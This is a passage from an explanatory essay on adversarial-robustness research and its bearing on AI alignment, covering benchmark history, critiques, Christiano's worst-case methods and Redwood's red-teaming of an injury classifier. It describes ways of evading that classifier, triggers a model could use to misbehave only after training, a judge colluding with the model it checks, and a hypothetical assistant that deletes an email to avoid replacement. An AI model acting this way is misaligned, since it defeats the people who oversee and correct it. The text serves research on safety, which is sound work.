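If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the winning label has 99% of the vote, then $R$ is about 0.58. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.74, well outside the certified region. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the system could certify a distance of only about 0.95 with 99.9% confidence. Doubling the noise would make it possible to certify 1.74, but the winning label would need more than 99.97% of the vote on copies so noisy that much of a small photograph is hard to make out. The defender therefore has to choose between certifying only very small changes and using a classifier that is often wrong.

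### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 year by year

RobustBench made defences comparable by testing them with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks published in 2020. The figures below are for changes of up to 8/255. The 2018 figure comes from tests by Athalye and colleagues, so it is only roughly comparable. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reproduces part of the RobustBench leaderboard, supplies the figures for 2020 and 2021.

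| Year | Robust accuracy of a leading model | How its developers trained or changed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 47% | Adversarial training |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Added unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 65.87% | Used a much larger network |
| 2021 | 66.10% | Added artificial images |
| June 2022 | 66.6% | Best result at that date |
| 2023 | 71.07% | Used better artificial images and a modified network |
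| 2024 | 75.28% | Used more data and computing power, then altered the trained network |
| July 2026 | 75.28% | No newer entry |

The best score rose by less than one point between 2020 and mid-2022, then by almost nine points in the next two years. Bunzel found no leaderboard entry newer than 2024, which may partly be because researchers moved on to language models. Over the whole period, the share of attacked images on which leading models failed fell from about half to about a quarter.

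The latest record should be treated with some caution. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the score from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining the model, by adding a step before each place where the network transforms its internal values. The step replaces any value close to its average over the training images with that average, and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little useful information, but an attacker can exploit them.

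This step also makes the gradient zero for every value it replaces, as Amini and colleagues note when explaining why they add it after training. In this respect it is similar to the defences that misled testers in 2018. AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, which helps guard against the same mistake, but an attack designed for this particular defence may still do better. The earlier 73.71% is therefore a safer estimate of what adversarial training can do.

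Scores are lower on harder tasks. The best model's robust accuracy is 44.78% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the best score is 62.12%, but the attacker may change each value by only half as much.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group ran a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best results on four benchmarks at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were robust accuracy on CIFAR-10; MATH, a set of mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of specialised knowledge; and Something Something v2, a test of recognising actions in videos.

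| Benchmark | Prediction for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress was slower than predicted. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving quickly while safety was improving slowly. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he summarized the first round by saying that forecasters had underestimated progress, which is true only of the other three benchmarks.

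However, the forecasters missed by much less on robustness than on mathematics. The robustness result was near the edge of what they thought plausible, whereas the MATH and MMLU results were outside their 90% ranges. The best robust accuracy passed 70.4% in 2023, roughly a year later than forecast. The prizes were also small, averaging about $20 per participant for each question.

Language models got better at MATH as companies built larger models for many other purposes, while robust image classifiers had no comparable outside source of improvement. Slow progress on this benchmark therefore shows that general progress in AI did little to improve robustness over that year, but it is weak evidence about what researchers could have achieved with the resources that language models received.

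### Carlini's warning to alignment researchers

Carlini told the alignment researchers that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He showed them a chart of the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The trend had made him optimistic in 2020, because extending it would have put the score at around 90% by the time of the talk, but he said progress had instead plateaued. The best score rose in 2023 and 2024, so "plateaued" is too strong for the whole period since 2020, though the score is still about fifteen points below that projection.

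The most worrying part of Carlini's argument is about testing. People have to hunt for security flaws in ordinary software one by one, but an attacker can find an image classifier's errors with the same method used to train it, by adjusting the image instead of the parameters. As he put it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Defenders could therefore check their work unusually well, yet they still published defences that failed within days of a proper test. Carlini expected alignment researchers to have a harder time, because they can't write down a formula for the behaviour they want to rule out.

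He also said that people who aren't worried about attackers should care, because an adversary provides an estimate of the worst case. If a person trying to make a system fail can't do it, chance won't either. He applied this to a model discovering by chance how to deceive its user, which is unlikely if someone deliberately trying to make that happen can't.

This reasoning works in only one direction, because an attacker's success is weak evidence of how often a failure would happen by accident. In the linear cat-and-dog example, a random change would need about 28 times its usual effect to flip an answer that a tailored change flips easily, so such an accident would practically never happen.

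A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attacker was skilled and free to try anything that might happen in real use. Each of the broken defences had first withstood an attack, which its designers wrongly took as proof that it was robust. The argument is strongest when errors are found by search rather than by chance, as in reward hacking.

### Whether the problem was too hard or too artificial

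Carlini conceded that his field might have picked too hard a problem. The attacker knows everything about the model and can change any pixel, while the defender has to give the right answer every time. There is also evidence that part of the task is impossible, because limits on changes to an image are meant to keep its correct label the same, and a limit of 8/255 doesn't always do that for such small images.

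Bartoldson and colleagues checked this with the 2,629 test images on which their best model failed under attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 each tried to label the altered images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were no longer valid. Some had become unrecognisable, and others now looked like clear images of something else.

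Leaving out those 727 pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. People's average accuracy on the valid pictures is 96.46%, assuming they get every picture right that the model got right. The comparison favors people because the attack was designed to fool the model, and three colleagues are a very small sample. Even so, 1,902 of the model's 2,629 failures were on valid pictures. The invalid pictures are a reason not to expect 100% accuracy, but they account for only a little more than a quarter of the failures.

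The complaint that the problem was artificial is stronger. Real attackers seldom have to limit how much they change the pixels, and Athalye and colleagues noted that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against others. The rise from 47% to about 75% is real progress on the problem researchers set themselves, but it doesn't measure how much safer a system would be against an attacker who uses other methods.

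The great advantage of the artificial rules was that researchers could prove a claimed defence didn't work. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether a defence against adversarial images worked, and that he knew of nobody who could do that for a language model. If the goal had been vaguer, many of the broken defences might still count as successes.

The benchmark is also more useful for challenging strong claims than for supporting them. A perfect score would not show that an AI system would behave well in every situation. But Christiano had suggested that making image classifiers robust might be a prerequisite for more ambitious work, and researchers still can't do it reliably even with ten classes. Anyone who claims to have made a more complicated system safe against a much less restricted attacker therefore needs to explain why that task is easier. It may be easier because, for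 example, the system can refuse to respond or the attacker gets only a few attempts. Carlini advised looking for problems of that sort, which researchers can solve without first solving adversarial examples.

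## The arguments for treating it as security work

Years before Carlini warned alignment researchers, others had begun to question whether research on adversarial examples was worth as much as its supporters claimed. In July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues wrote that defences against small perturbations had only a weak security motivation. In 2020, Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, gave a broader category of robustness research one point out of ten for helping to prevent human extinction. Alex Ray, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in an online comment that adversarial training had been "over-hyped" as AI safety.

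These are the views of individuals. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI published in 2023, reports that the safety community had "often assumed" that more capable models would become robust without special effort. But this describes what other people thought, so it is weaker evidence than their own words.

The label "security work" also only loosely fits these objections. Gilmer and colleagues thought research on small perturbations was poor security work and suggested that researchers present it as a contribution to machine learning instead.

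### Few attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers on defences used the small-perturbation rule. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes nobody could notice, and found no compelling example.

Many of the papers mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. That attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars already have to cope with missing signs. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines could cover the number plate with mud, which would stop both computers and people from reading it. Altering the plate so that only a computer misreads it would help little, because a person may check the photograph.

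Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences cause the classifier to make more mistakes on such images, which makes it easier to beat in this way than a classifier with no defence.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with this part of the paper and added a section of his own. He argued that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Developers should therefore estimate how often an attacker will be present. Suppose a defence loses $c$ percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $r$ points on attacked ones. If a share $q$ of inputs come from attackers, the defence reduces the total number of mistakes when

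$$q\,r > (1-q)\,c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{c}{c+r}.$$

In one comparison the paper reproduces, the defence is worth having only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The threshold is similar on CIFAR-10, at about 7.3%, because the most robust model scores 5.9 points lower than the best ordinary classifier on ordinary images and about 75 points higher on attacked ones.

This calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake under attack is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.008%. A defence that makes no sense for sorting holiday photographs could therefore be well worth having in a system whose failure would be catastrophic, provided the defence was built for the kind of attackers the system faces.

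Later evidence mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues' account of what attackers do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argued that people who attack real systems rely on guesswork and simple tricks. The paper quotes the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that a cybercriminal's main expense is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious signature, not working out the adversarial change. He also asked why his company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got through.

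*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for software that detects intruders on computer networks, saying there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade such software. The paper relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this claim, so it is not an independent check. Grosse (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found a more mixed result. The threat models behind the six most-studied attacks all applied somewhere in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had information they would rarely get.

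Spammers and malware writers still produce deliberately chosen inputs all the time, and Gilmer and colleagues used both as examples of realistic attackers. A spammer can draw a new image from scratch instead of slightly altering an old one. Real attackers therefore have more freedom than the standard rules allow, which makes the defender's problem harder. Two months after the paper appeared, Brown and colleagues announced their bird-or-bicycle contest, which put no limit on how far an attacker could change a picture. Goodfellow worked on both the paper and the contest.

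Catherine Olsson, another member of the contest team, gave a different reply in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (catherio, 2019). Olsson agreed that most justifications for worrying about adversarial examples were too literal, but still considered the examples "highly worth studying" as a proof of concept. Even if no one ever attacks a stop sign, they prove that a system is unsafe if its safety depends on a classifier never making an obvious mistake. Because a proof of concept has to succeed only once, this is a good reason to take the discovery of adversarial examples seriously but a weaker reason to write thousands more papers under the same rules.

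### Companies have their own reasons to pay

Critch's objection was that the work would get done anyway. He scored ten research areas for their help with existential safety, by which he meant preventing AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He also estimated how neglected each area had been in 2015, how neglected it was in 2020 and how neglected it would be in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Four of the ten were:

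| Research area | Help with existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Out-of-distribution robustness is much broader than adversarial robustness. It covers any important difference between a system's training conditions and the conditions in which people use it, whether or not someone is trying to make it fail. One example is a delivery robot encountering snow for the first time. Critch didn't score adversarial robustness separately, so his 1/10 can't be read as a judgment of that subject alone.

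He argued that technology companies need reliable systems before they can sell products based on them. He thought these "myopic commercial incentives" pushed so strongly towards robustness that it had never been particularly neglected and probably never would be. He was more worried about interactions among many AI systems and institutions, and he said robustness research would help more if researchers took those interactions into account.

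Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues took a less favourable view of commercial incentives in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). They wrote that competition can push companies into shortcuts, as when Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The paper argued that companies have reasons to make systems partly robust but tend not to prepare for extreme events unlike any they have seen.

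A calculation in Critch's own post helps to explain the gap. He imagines an operation that AI systems carry out a million times and that must never cause a disaster. If $p$ is the average probability that one operation is safe, and the operations are independent, then 55% confidence in all of them requires

$$p^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.55, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx 99.99994\%.$$

Customers might be very happy with a product that fails once in 10,000 uses, but it would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Companies can therefore have a strong incentive to improve reliability and still stop far short of the level that a catastrophic risk requires. Critch recognized part of this problem. He thought robustness research was educational because it could help people judge whether something that had been safe a thousand times in a controlled setting would stay safe a million times as conditions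 changed.

Companies were also slow to pay for defences against deliberate attacks, as studies collected by Apruzzese and colleagues show. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning. A 2021 study of mobile apps found that 41% of those using machine learning did nothing to protect their models. When researchers asked practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general reaction was "Why do so?" These studies predate the widespread use of chatbots, which gave companies a more pressing reason to pay for defences.

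Critch's objection is also in tension with the one from Gilmer and colleagues. If hardly any real attackers use small perturbations, companies have little commercial reason to defend against them. Anyone who sets the subject aside because such attackers are so rare can't also rely on industry to solve it, unless some other group of customers wants a solution.

Even so, adversarial robustness hardly seems neglected, given the nine thousand papers Carlini refers to. Critch was right that many people would work on this part of the wider subject, but their work doesn't show that companies would pay for enough of it.

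### Defences that don't carry over

Ray objected to the research itself. Ray remembered whole rooms of conference posters on small-perturbation attacks and defences. Nearly all of them claimed to help with AI safety, alignment or robustness, and Ray thought nearly all of those claims were wrong, partly because training against one kind of attack did not reliably protect against another.

Gilmer and colleagues had tested this on the best available defence for handwritten digits, which Mądry's group had produced by adversarial training. Nobody had broken it within its own rules, which limited how much each pixel could change. Gilmer's group ignored that limit and altered only the background, so that a person could still easily read the digit, and accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the model, and needed a median of six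 attempts to cause a mistake.

This result was disappointing for the original research plan. Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant small perturbations to be an easily measured toy problem, and hoped that solving it would also solve others. Instead, the best defences came from training directly against the measure, and they did not seem to work under other rules. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) wrote that most improvised defences of the past decade had proved flawed and had contributed little measurable progress. They warned that research on language models risked repeating this history, with worse consequences in the real world.

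Ray also called adversarial training "foremost a capabilities booster". A research team trains a model not to make the errors the team can see, which makes the model more useful but leaves the errors nobody can see. If so, the work might speed up AI development without making the models much safer. Ray suspected that adversarial training also adds new adversarial examples as it removes old ones, but called this a wild conjecture and was willing to change position if someone measured the effect.

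The charge about capability is mostly wrong for images. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside (2022), in a post from their series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, point out that adversarial training greatly reduces an image classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Nearly every other method in the area also fails to improve general abilities. The average loss of 7.9 points among comparable models on RobustBench is consistent with this. Hendrycks and Woodside think adversarial examples written by people seem to make language models more capable in general, although automatically generated ones have little effect. Ray's charge is therefore more plausible for language models than for the small-perturbation research on those posters.

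The failure to carry over is the more serious part of the complaint, and supporters of robustness research largely accepted it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended studying attacks that people can notice and attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. Gilmer and colleagues suggested reserving some kinds of alteration for the test. For example, a model trained on blurred and rotated pictures might be tested on pictures with lines drawn across them.

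Better tests would reveal narrow defences sooner, but they wouldn't guarantee that anyone finds a broad one. Developers can train only against attacks that they or their programs can produce, whatever limits they put on the attacker. Ray's objection, which begins with small perturbations, therefore applies to adversarial training in general. Ray still saw some use for the method in machine-learning research but doubted that it was a good path to aligned AI.

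### Bad aims and bad inputs

A misaligned system can do harm when its inputs are ordinary. For example, an AI assistant that manages a company's computers might somehow acquire the aim of avoiding replacement. It could then delete an email about its replacement because it understood the email correctly. Nobody would have tampered with the email, so making the assistant better at reading altered text would not prevent the deletion. The improvement might even make the assistant harder to stop, since its overseers would have fewer ways to confuse it.

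Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks alignment requires the mindset of a computer security specialist, who assumes somebody will look for every weakness. Pope replies that most fields don't work like computer security, and that training an AI system is more like raising a child. A system in training doesn't face adversaries to the same extent as a computer on a network, though it may face hostile users later.

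Even people who defended robustness research separated it from alignment. Hendrycks and Woodside define robustness as reducing vulnerability to hazards from outside the model, and alignment as reducing the hazards of a model that pursues the wrong goals. By these definitions, the objection that robustness is not alignment is correct.

The best reply is that a harmful search for a model's errors can happen without an outside attacker. Hendrycks and Woodside describe an AI system whose task is to maximise a score assigned by another model, which is meant to represent human values. The system may learn to exploit the scoring model's errors, as in the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described. Gilmer and colleagues, who approached the subject from security, made the same connection when they called adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops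 being useful once people treat it as a target.

Hendrycks and Woodside go further and say that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimise. That is true only if "fully robust" means correct about human values in every situation, and building such a model would require solving most of the alignment problem. A scoring model that resisted every adversarial attack would still give Taylor's toxic sandwich the top score if it measured the wrong thing.

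*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, gives another reason to study them even if nobody expects an attacker. Developers may believe they have trained a machine to recognise birds when it has learned a stranger category that matches birds only in ordinary photographs. A system's aims might likewise differ from what its developers intended without their noticing. This is a good reason to be less sure of what a model has learned, though an adversarial picture of a bird doesn't show how to find or correct a bad aim.

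*Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* connects the two problems. Carlini told his audience that a language model can look aligned on the questions people naturally ask, but that they want one that stays aligned in the worst case. If a misaligned system behaves badly only in rare circumstances, the kind of search Christiano proposed could expose it. The assistant that deletes an email is misaligned because of its aims, but its developers might first learn about those aims by inventing an email that leads it to act on them.

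### The case for keeping it among the safety problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* names four problems ready for research: robustness, monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment, and what it calls external safety, which includes protecting AI systems from cyberattacks. It discusses adversarial robustness alongside preparation for rare and extreme events such as the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading systems briefly cut the value of shares by about a trillion dollars.

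Hendrycks and colleagues gave two reasons for starting early. First, a report for the US Department of Defense found that people make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in its development. Second, it takes time to learn whether a solution works. Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof that four colours are enough to colour any map was accepted for years before somebody found the mistake. The history of adversarial defences supports the second reason fairly well, since expert reviewers accepted many that later failed.

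The paper was for academics, and Hendrycks and Woodside later wrote that many of them would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. They published that discussion in a post a year after the paper. The post rates each research area with one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability (how easily researchers can make progress).

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
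|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness the top mark for importance, but they gave almost every area that mark, which makes their other marks more informative. They gave adversarial robustness the lowest mark for neglectedness, so they agreed with Critch that plenty of people were working on it. They disagreed with him about how much success would matter. They considered high reliability necessary for safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and adversarial robustness necessary for high reliability.

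They also thought the researchers already in the field were missing important parts of the subject. Academic researchers lacked the computing power to study large systems, and few people studied attackers with large budgets or unfamiliar methods. On this view, another paper on slight changes to small photographs would add little, but a company with enough computing power could still do neglected work.

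Hendrycks and Woodside defended the focus on images on the grounds that, in 2022, attacks on image classifiers were stronger than attacks on text systems. An attacker could use gradients to find an image classifier's errors very efficiently. If attacks on every kind of system will eventually become stronger, working on images gives researchers early practice in defending against strong attacks. But this practice helps only if the lessons transfer, and Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that image and text researchers did not seem to be learning much from each other.

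That was one of four criticisms they listed, without endorsing them all. Another was that most researchers studied particular small changes to images and ignored large distortions and unforeseen attacks. Both concern the choice of test problem, and researchers can answer them by studying other attackers and other kinds of model. A third was that existing methods greatly reduced general performance. This could apply to any defence, but how serious it is depends on the size of the loss, which has shrunk for image classifiers.

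The remaining criticism, which applies to the whole problem, is that two intelligent systems able to reason about each other will necessarily collude, whatever their goals. If a false answer from the judge would serve the goals of both the model in training and the model judging it, it doesn't matter how well the judge resists deception. The claim that collusion is inevitable is very strong, since systems with conflicting goals may have nothing to gain from cooperating. But collusion and bad aims would both remain possible even if researchers tested against the most realistic attacker they could imagine instead of small perturbations.

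## Adversarial training for failures that must never happen

Christiano wanted to use adversarial training to prevent failures so bad that developers can't let them happen once and then correct them. His case for it doesn't depend on small perturbations, or even on an outside attacker, so most of the objections to the image research don't apply to it. After he proposed a red team in 2016, he and others worked out more exactly when developers would need such a method. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then tried adversarial training on a language model.

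### When average performance is enough

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Film recommendations would qualify, because a bad one wastes an evening at most. In such situations, developers can let the system act, see what goes wrong and retrain it. If conditions change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts, so only its average performance over a long period matters.

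Christiano turns this into a bound. Suppose $\rho$ is the most that a single decision can cost, $k$ is how many decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss should grow no faster than

$$\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T}.$$

The average loss per decision is then about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as decisions accumulate. If a bad decision costs at most \$10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, the average loss is around \$1 after a million decisions and 10 cents after a hundred million, ignoring a constant factor. But if a single decision could let an AI system take control of its own training, $\rho$ is so large that the bound is useless.

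The known proofs of such bounds don't cover neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. He also doesn't regard low-stakes situations as safe, because a society could deteriorate as AI systems made thousands of small changes that people didn't understand.

Christiano roughly divides alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on Redwood's experiment, uses the same division in a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. In the low-stakes problem, the difficulty is telling whether an action was good. With catastrophes, developers may be able to recognise a disaster, but they have to prevent it without having seen one before.

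In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues define that second half as a setting with a measure of ordinary performance and a kind of failure that must never happen in use. They assume that people can recognise the failure in any example they examine closely. A company might pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training but couldn't pay them to check hundreds of millions afterwards.

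A good average says little about such failures. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gives a simple model of the problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). A system has passed $m$ tests without a failure and will now act $n$ times, with the same unknown chance of failure each time. If every value of that chance seemed equally likely before the tests, the probability of at least one failure in use is

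$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million tests without a failure, a million uses still carry a 50% risk of disaster. Reducing that to 1% would take about 99 tests for every use. These figures assume the tests are a fair sample of real use, which is false if the system can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each.

### Christiano's survey of worst-case techniques

In February 2018, Christiano set out three ways to make a system safe in the worst case: adversarial training, verification and transparency. He thought the difficulty of doing this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built by machine learning might be impossible.

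Christiano narrowed the task by focusing mainly on malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, rather than benign failures, which come from incompetence. This partly explains why protecting a powerful agent might be easier than protecting an image classifier. A classifier must label every picture correctly, but an agent that makes a benign mistake or does nothing has still avoided a malign failure.

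He worried that adversarial training's search for failures always misses some. He imagined that finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds. Searching a thousand times as long would then find only about ten more failures, while the world, which is far more complex than any training procedure, would keep producing others.

Verification means proving that no input makes the system behave badly. Certified image defences do this for small changes to a picture, but there the correct answer is known and the network is fairly small. Nobody has a formula for "catastrophe", so Christiano suggested training a model to imitate a human overseer's judgments and using that model as the definition. The model could be very slow, because the finished system wouldn't need to run it. He didn't consider any of his answers to the definition problem satisfactory on its own.

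Transparency means examining what happens inside a model. Christiano illustrated it with a thought experiment in which aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens test only behaviour, and after a few generations all the humans solve whatever they are given. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they fear death and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape. Christiano argued that a model's ability to do something cleverly harmful must come from parts of the model that were used during training, so people inspecting it might find warning signs while it handles ordinary training data.

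Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that all three techniques seemed hard to apply at scale with any guarantee. Adversarial training has to find every way the agent could fail, because a single missed failure is enough for a catastrophe. Shah thought researchers might conceivably meet that standard, but doubted they could ever have a strong argument that they had met it. The lack of a definition looked like a "deal-breaker" for verification unless researchers combined verification with something else, and checking a system against expensive human judgments would require far too many of those judgments. Transparency would improve safety but not guarantee it. Even so, Shah wanted more research on all three techniques.

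Christiano answered the point about cost by suggesting that avoiding catastrophe might be easy, even for a system whose main task is very hard. Proving that the system avoids catastrophe might then add little to the cost of training.

The image research supports Shah's doubt about knowing when the search is complete. Designers repeatedly believed a defence worked because their own attack had failed. Christiano's narrower target might make success more likely, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether they have succeeded.

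### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Some inputs are impossible to produce during training, however hard the adversary searches. Hubinger's example, which comes from Christiano, uses RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. A model could behave well until its input contained those primes, and only then do harm. The model could check for them with one multiplication, but to trigger the harm in a test, the adversary would have to find the primes, which nobody was known to have done when Hubinger wrote.

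A date works almost as well, because a model trained largely on web pages could treat any date later than those pages as evidence that training is over.

Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe an input instead of producing one. The description, which Christiano called a pseudo-input, might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how the model would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if that behaviour would be bad.

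Christiano wanted rules for which descriptions count. Without them, the adversary could submit "an input that makes the agent want to kill everyone", and no model could pass. Hubinger preferred to weigh each description by how likely the situation is to arise. If $\alpha$ is a description, the estimated danger is roughly

$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour}\mid \alpha).$$

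For example, if the factors have a 1% chance of appearing during use, and the model would then misbehave 90% of the time, the danger from that situation is 0.9%. Absurd descriptions need no special rule because their low probability already makes the calculated danger small.

The method solves the adversary's problem but gives the overseer a harder one. The overseer has to predict the model's behaviour on an input that nobody can show it, so it needs to understand the model's internal workings well enough that the model can't mislead it. Hubinger planned to use an enhanced version of the same model as the overseer, because it should know at least as much as the model it is checking. But that overseer may share the model's bad aims, so he suggested involving people at the start and using earlier versions of the model that they already trusted.

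### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood tried the ordinary form of adversarial training, with actual inputs, in a project that Christiano proposed. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues needed a failure that people could easily recognise and a model could plausibly learn to avoid, so they chose injuries in fiction. The system received three sentences of a story and had to write one more without introducing a new injury to any character.

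One language model generated the next sentence, and a separate classifier accepted or rejected it. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Contractors labelled the 166,210 passages used to train it, most of which were based on fan fiction. If the contractors weren't sure whether a passage contained an injury, the researchers treated it as if it did.

The team then attacked the classifier in three rounds:

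- Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but received a low injury score. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, paraphrased successful attacks. The researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier, which gave them 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904 examples.

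The contractors could write anything, so this threat model was much less restrictive than the one for images. People labelled the attempts and found that some contained no injury. After each round, the team trained a new classifier, removing enough of the original passages to keep the training set the same size.

The filter blocked any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury, and it rejected more than half of the proposed sentences. The language model could then propose another, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

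| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Safe passages wrongly rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The ordinary passages were a new random sample of 100,033, of which 2,447 contained injuries. Adversarial training made no visible difference to how many of these the classifier missed, but the sample was too small to detect one. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so the training could have made the classifier several times better or worse without a visible change in the results. The classifier was reliable on ordinary passages mainly because of its strict threshold, which it could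 use without adversarial training.

The attackers needed about twice as long to beat the final classifier as the original. The estimate for attackers without the tool is rough, with a 95% range of 31 to 67 minutes, but that whole range is above the original classifier's range.

The experiment also tested Ray's conjecture that adversarial training adds new errors as it removes old ones. The final classifier blocked most of the attacks that had beaten earlier versions, but the attacks that still beat it worked nearly as well on those versions. Most of its remaining errors therefore seem to have been old ones, which counts against the conjecture in this case.

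The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier by random sampling would require labeling 30,000 passages, at a cost of about \$10,000. A contractor searching deliberately with the tool could find one for about \$8. Most of the savings came from having a person search for failures, since the tool only cut the time per failure from twenty minutes to thirteen. The deliberately written failures also differed from those that random sampling would find, so they can't be used to measure the ordinary failure rate.

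### Why the team revised its account

Redwood's first announcement presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive AI. The team later said the tone had been too positive and that it regretted "giving a misleading impression" of its achievement. The team had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, but it "fell well short of that target".

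Random sampling still turned up failures, and deliberate searches found some extreme ones. After publishing the paper, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

The follow-up tests also showed that the classifier had hardly learned from the attacks. With an ordinary threshold of 50% instead of the very strict one, it labelled more than 99% of a separate set of tool-assisted rewrites as safe, though most contained injuries. The team blamed the small model and the small number of examples.

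The execution had other problems. The researchers had asked contractors to get the lowest score they could while keeping some injury in the passage, so the contractors wrote ambiguous cases. Of ten sampled passages that beat the final classifier, the most serious only implied that a character's father had died earlier. A classifier trained on many such passages had little chance to learn about graphic injuries such as exploding eyes. The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, so the contractors could keep repeating the same tricks.

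The researchers suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. That would explain why contractors using familiar methods took longer to find failures, while the researchers, using different methods, could still find terrible ones. If so, the doubling in time overstates how much safer the filter would be against other attackers.

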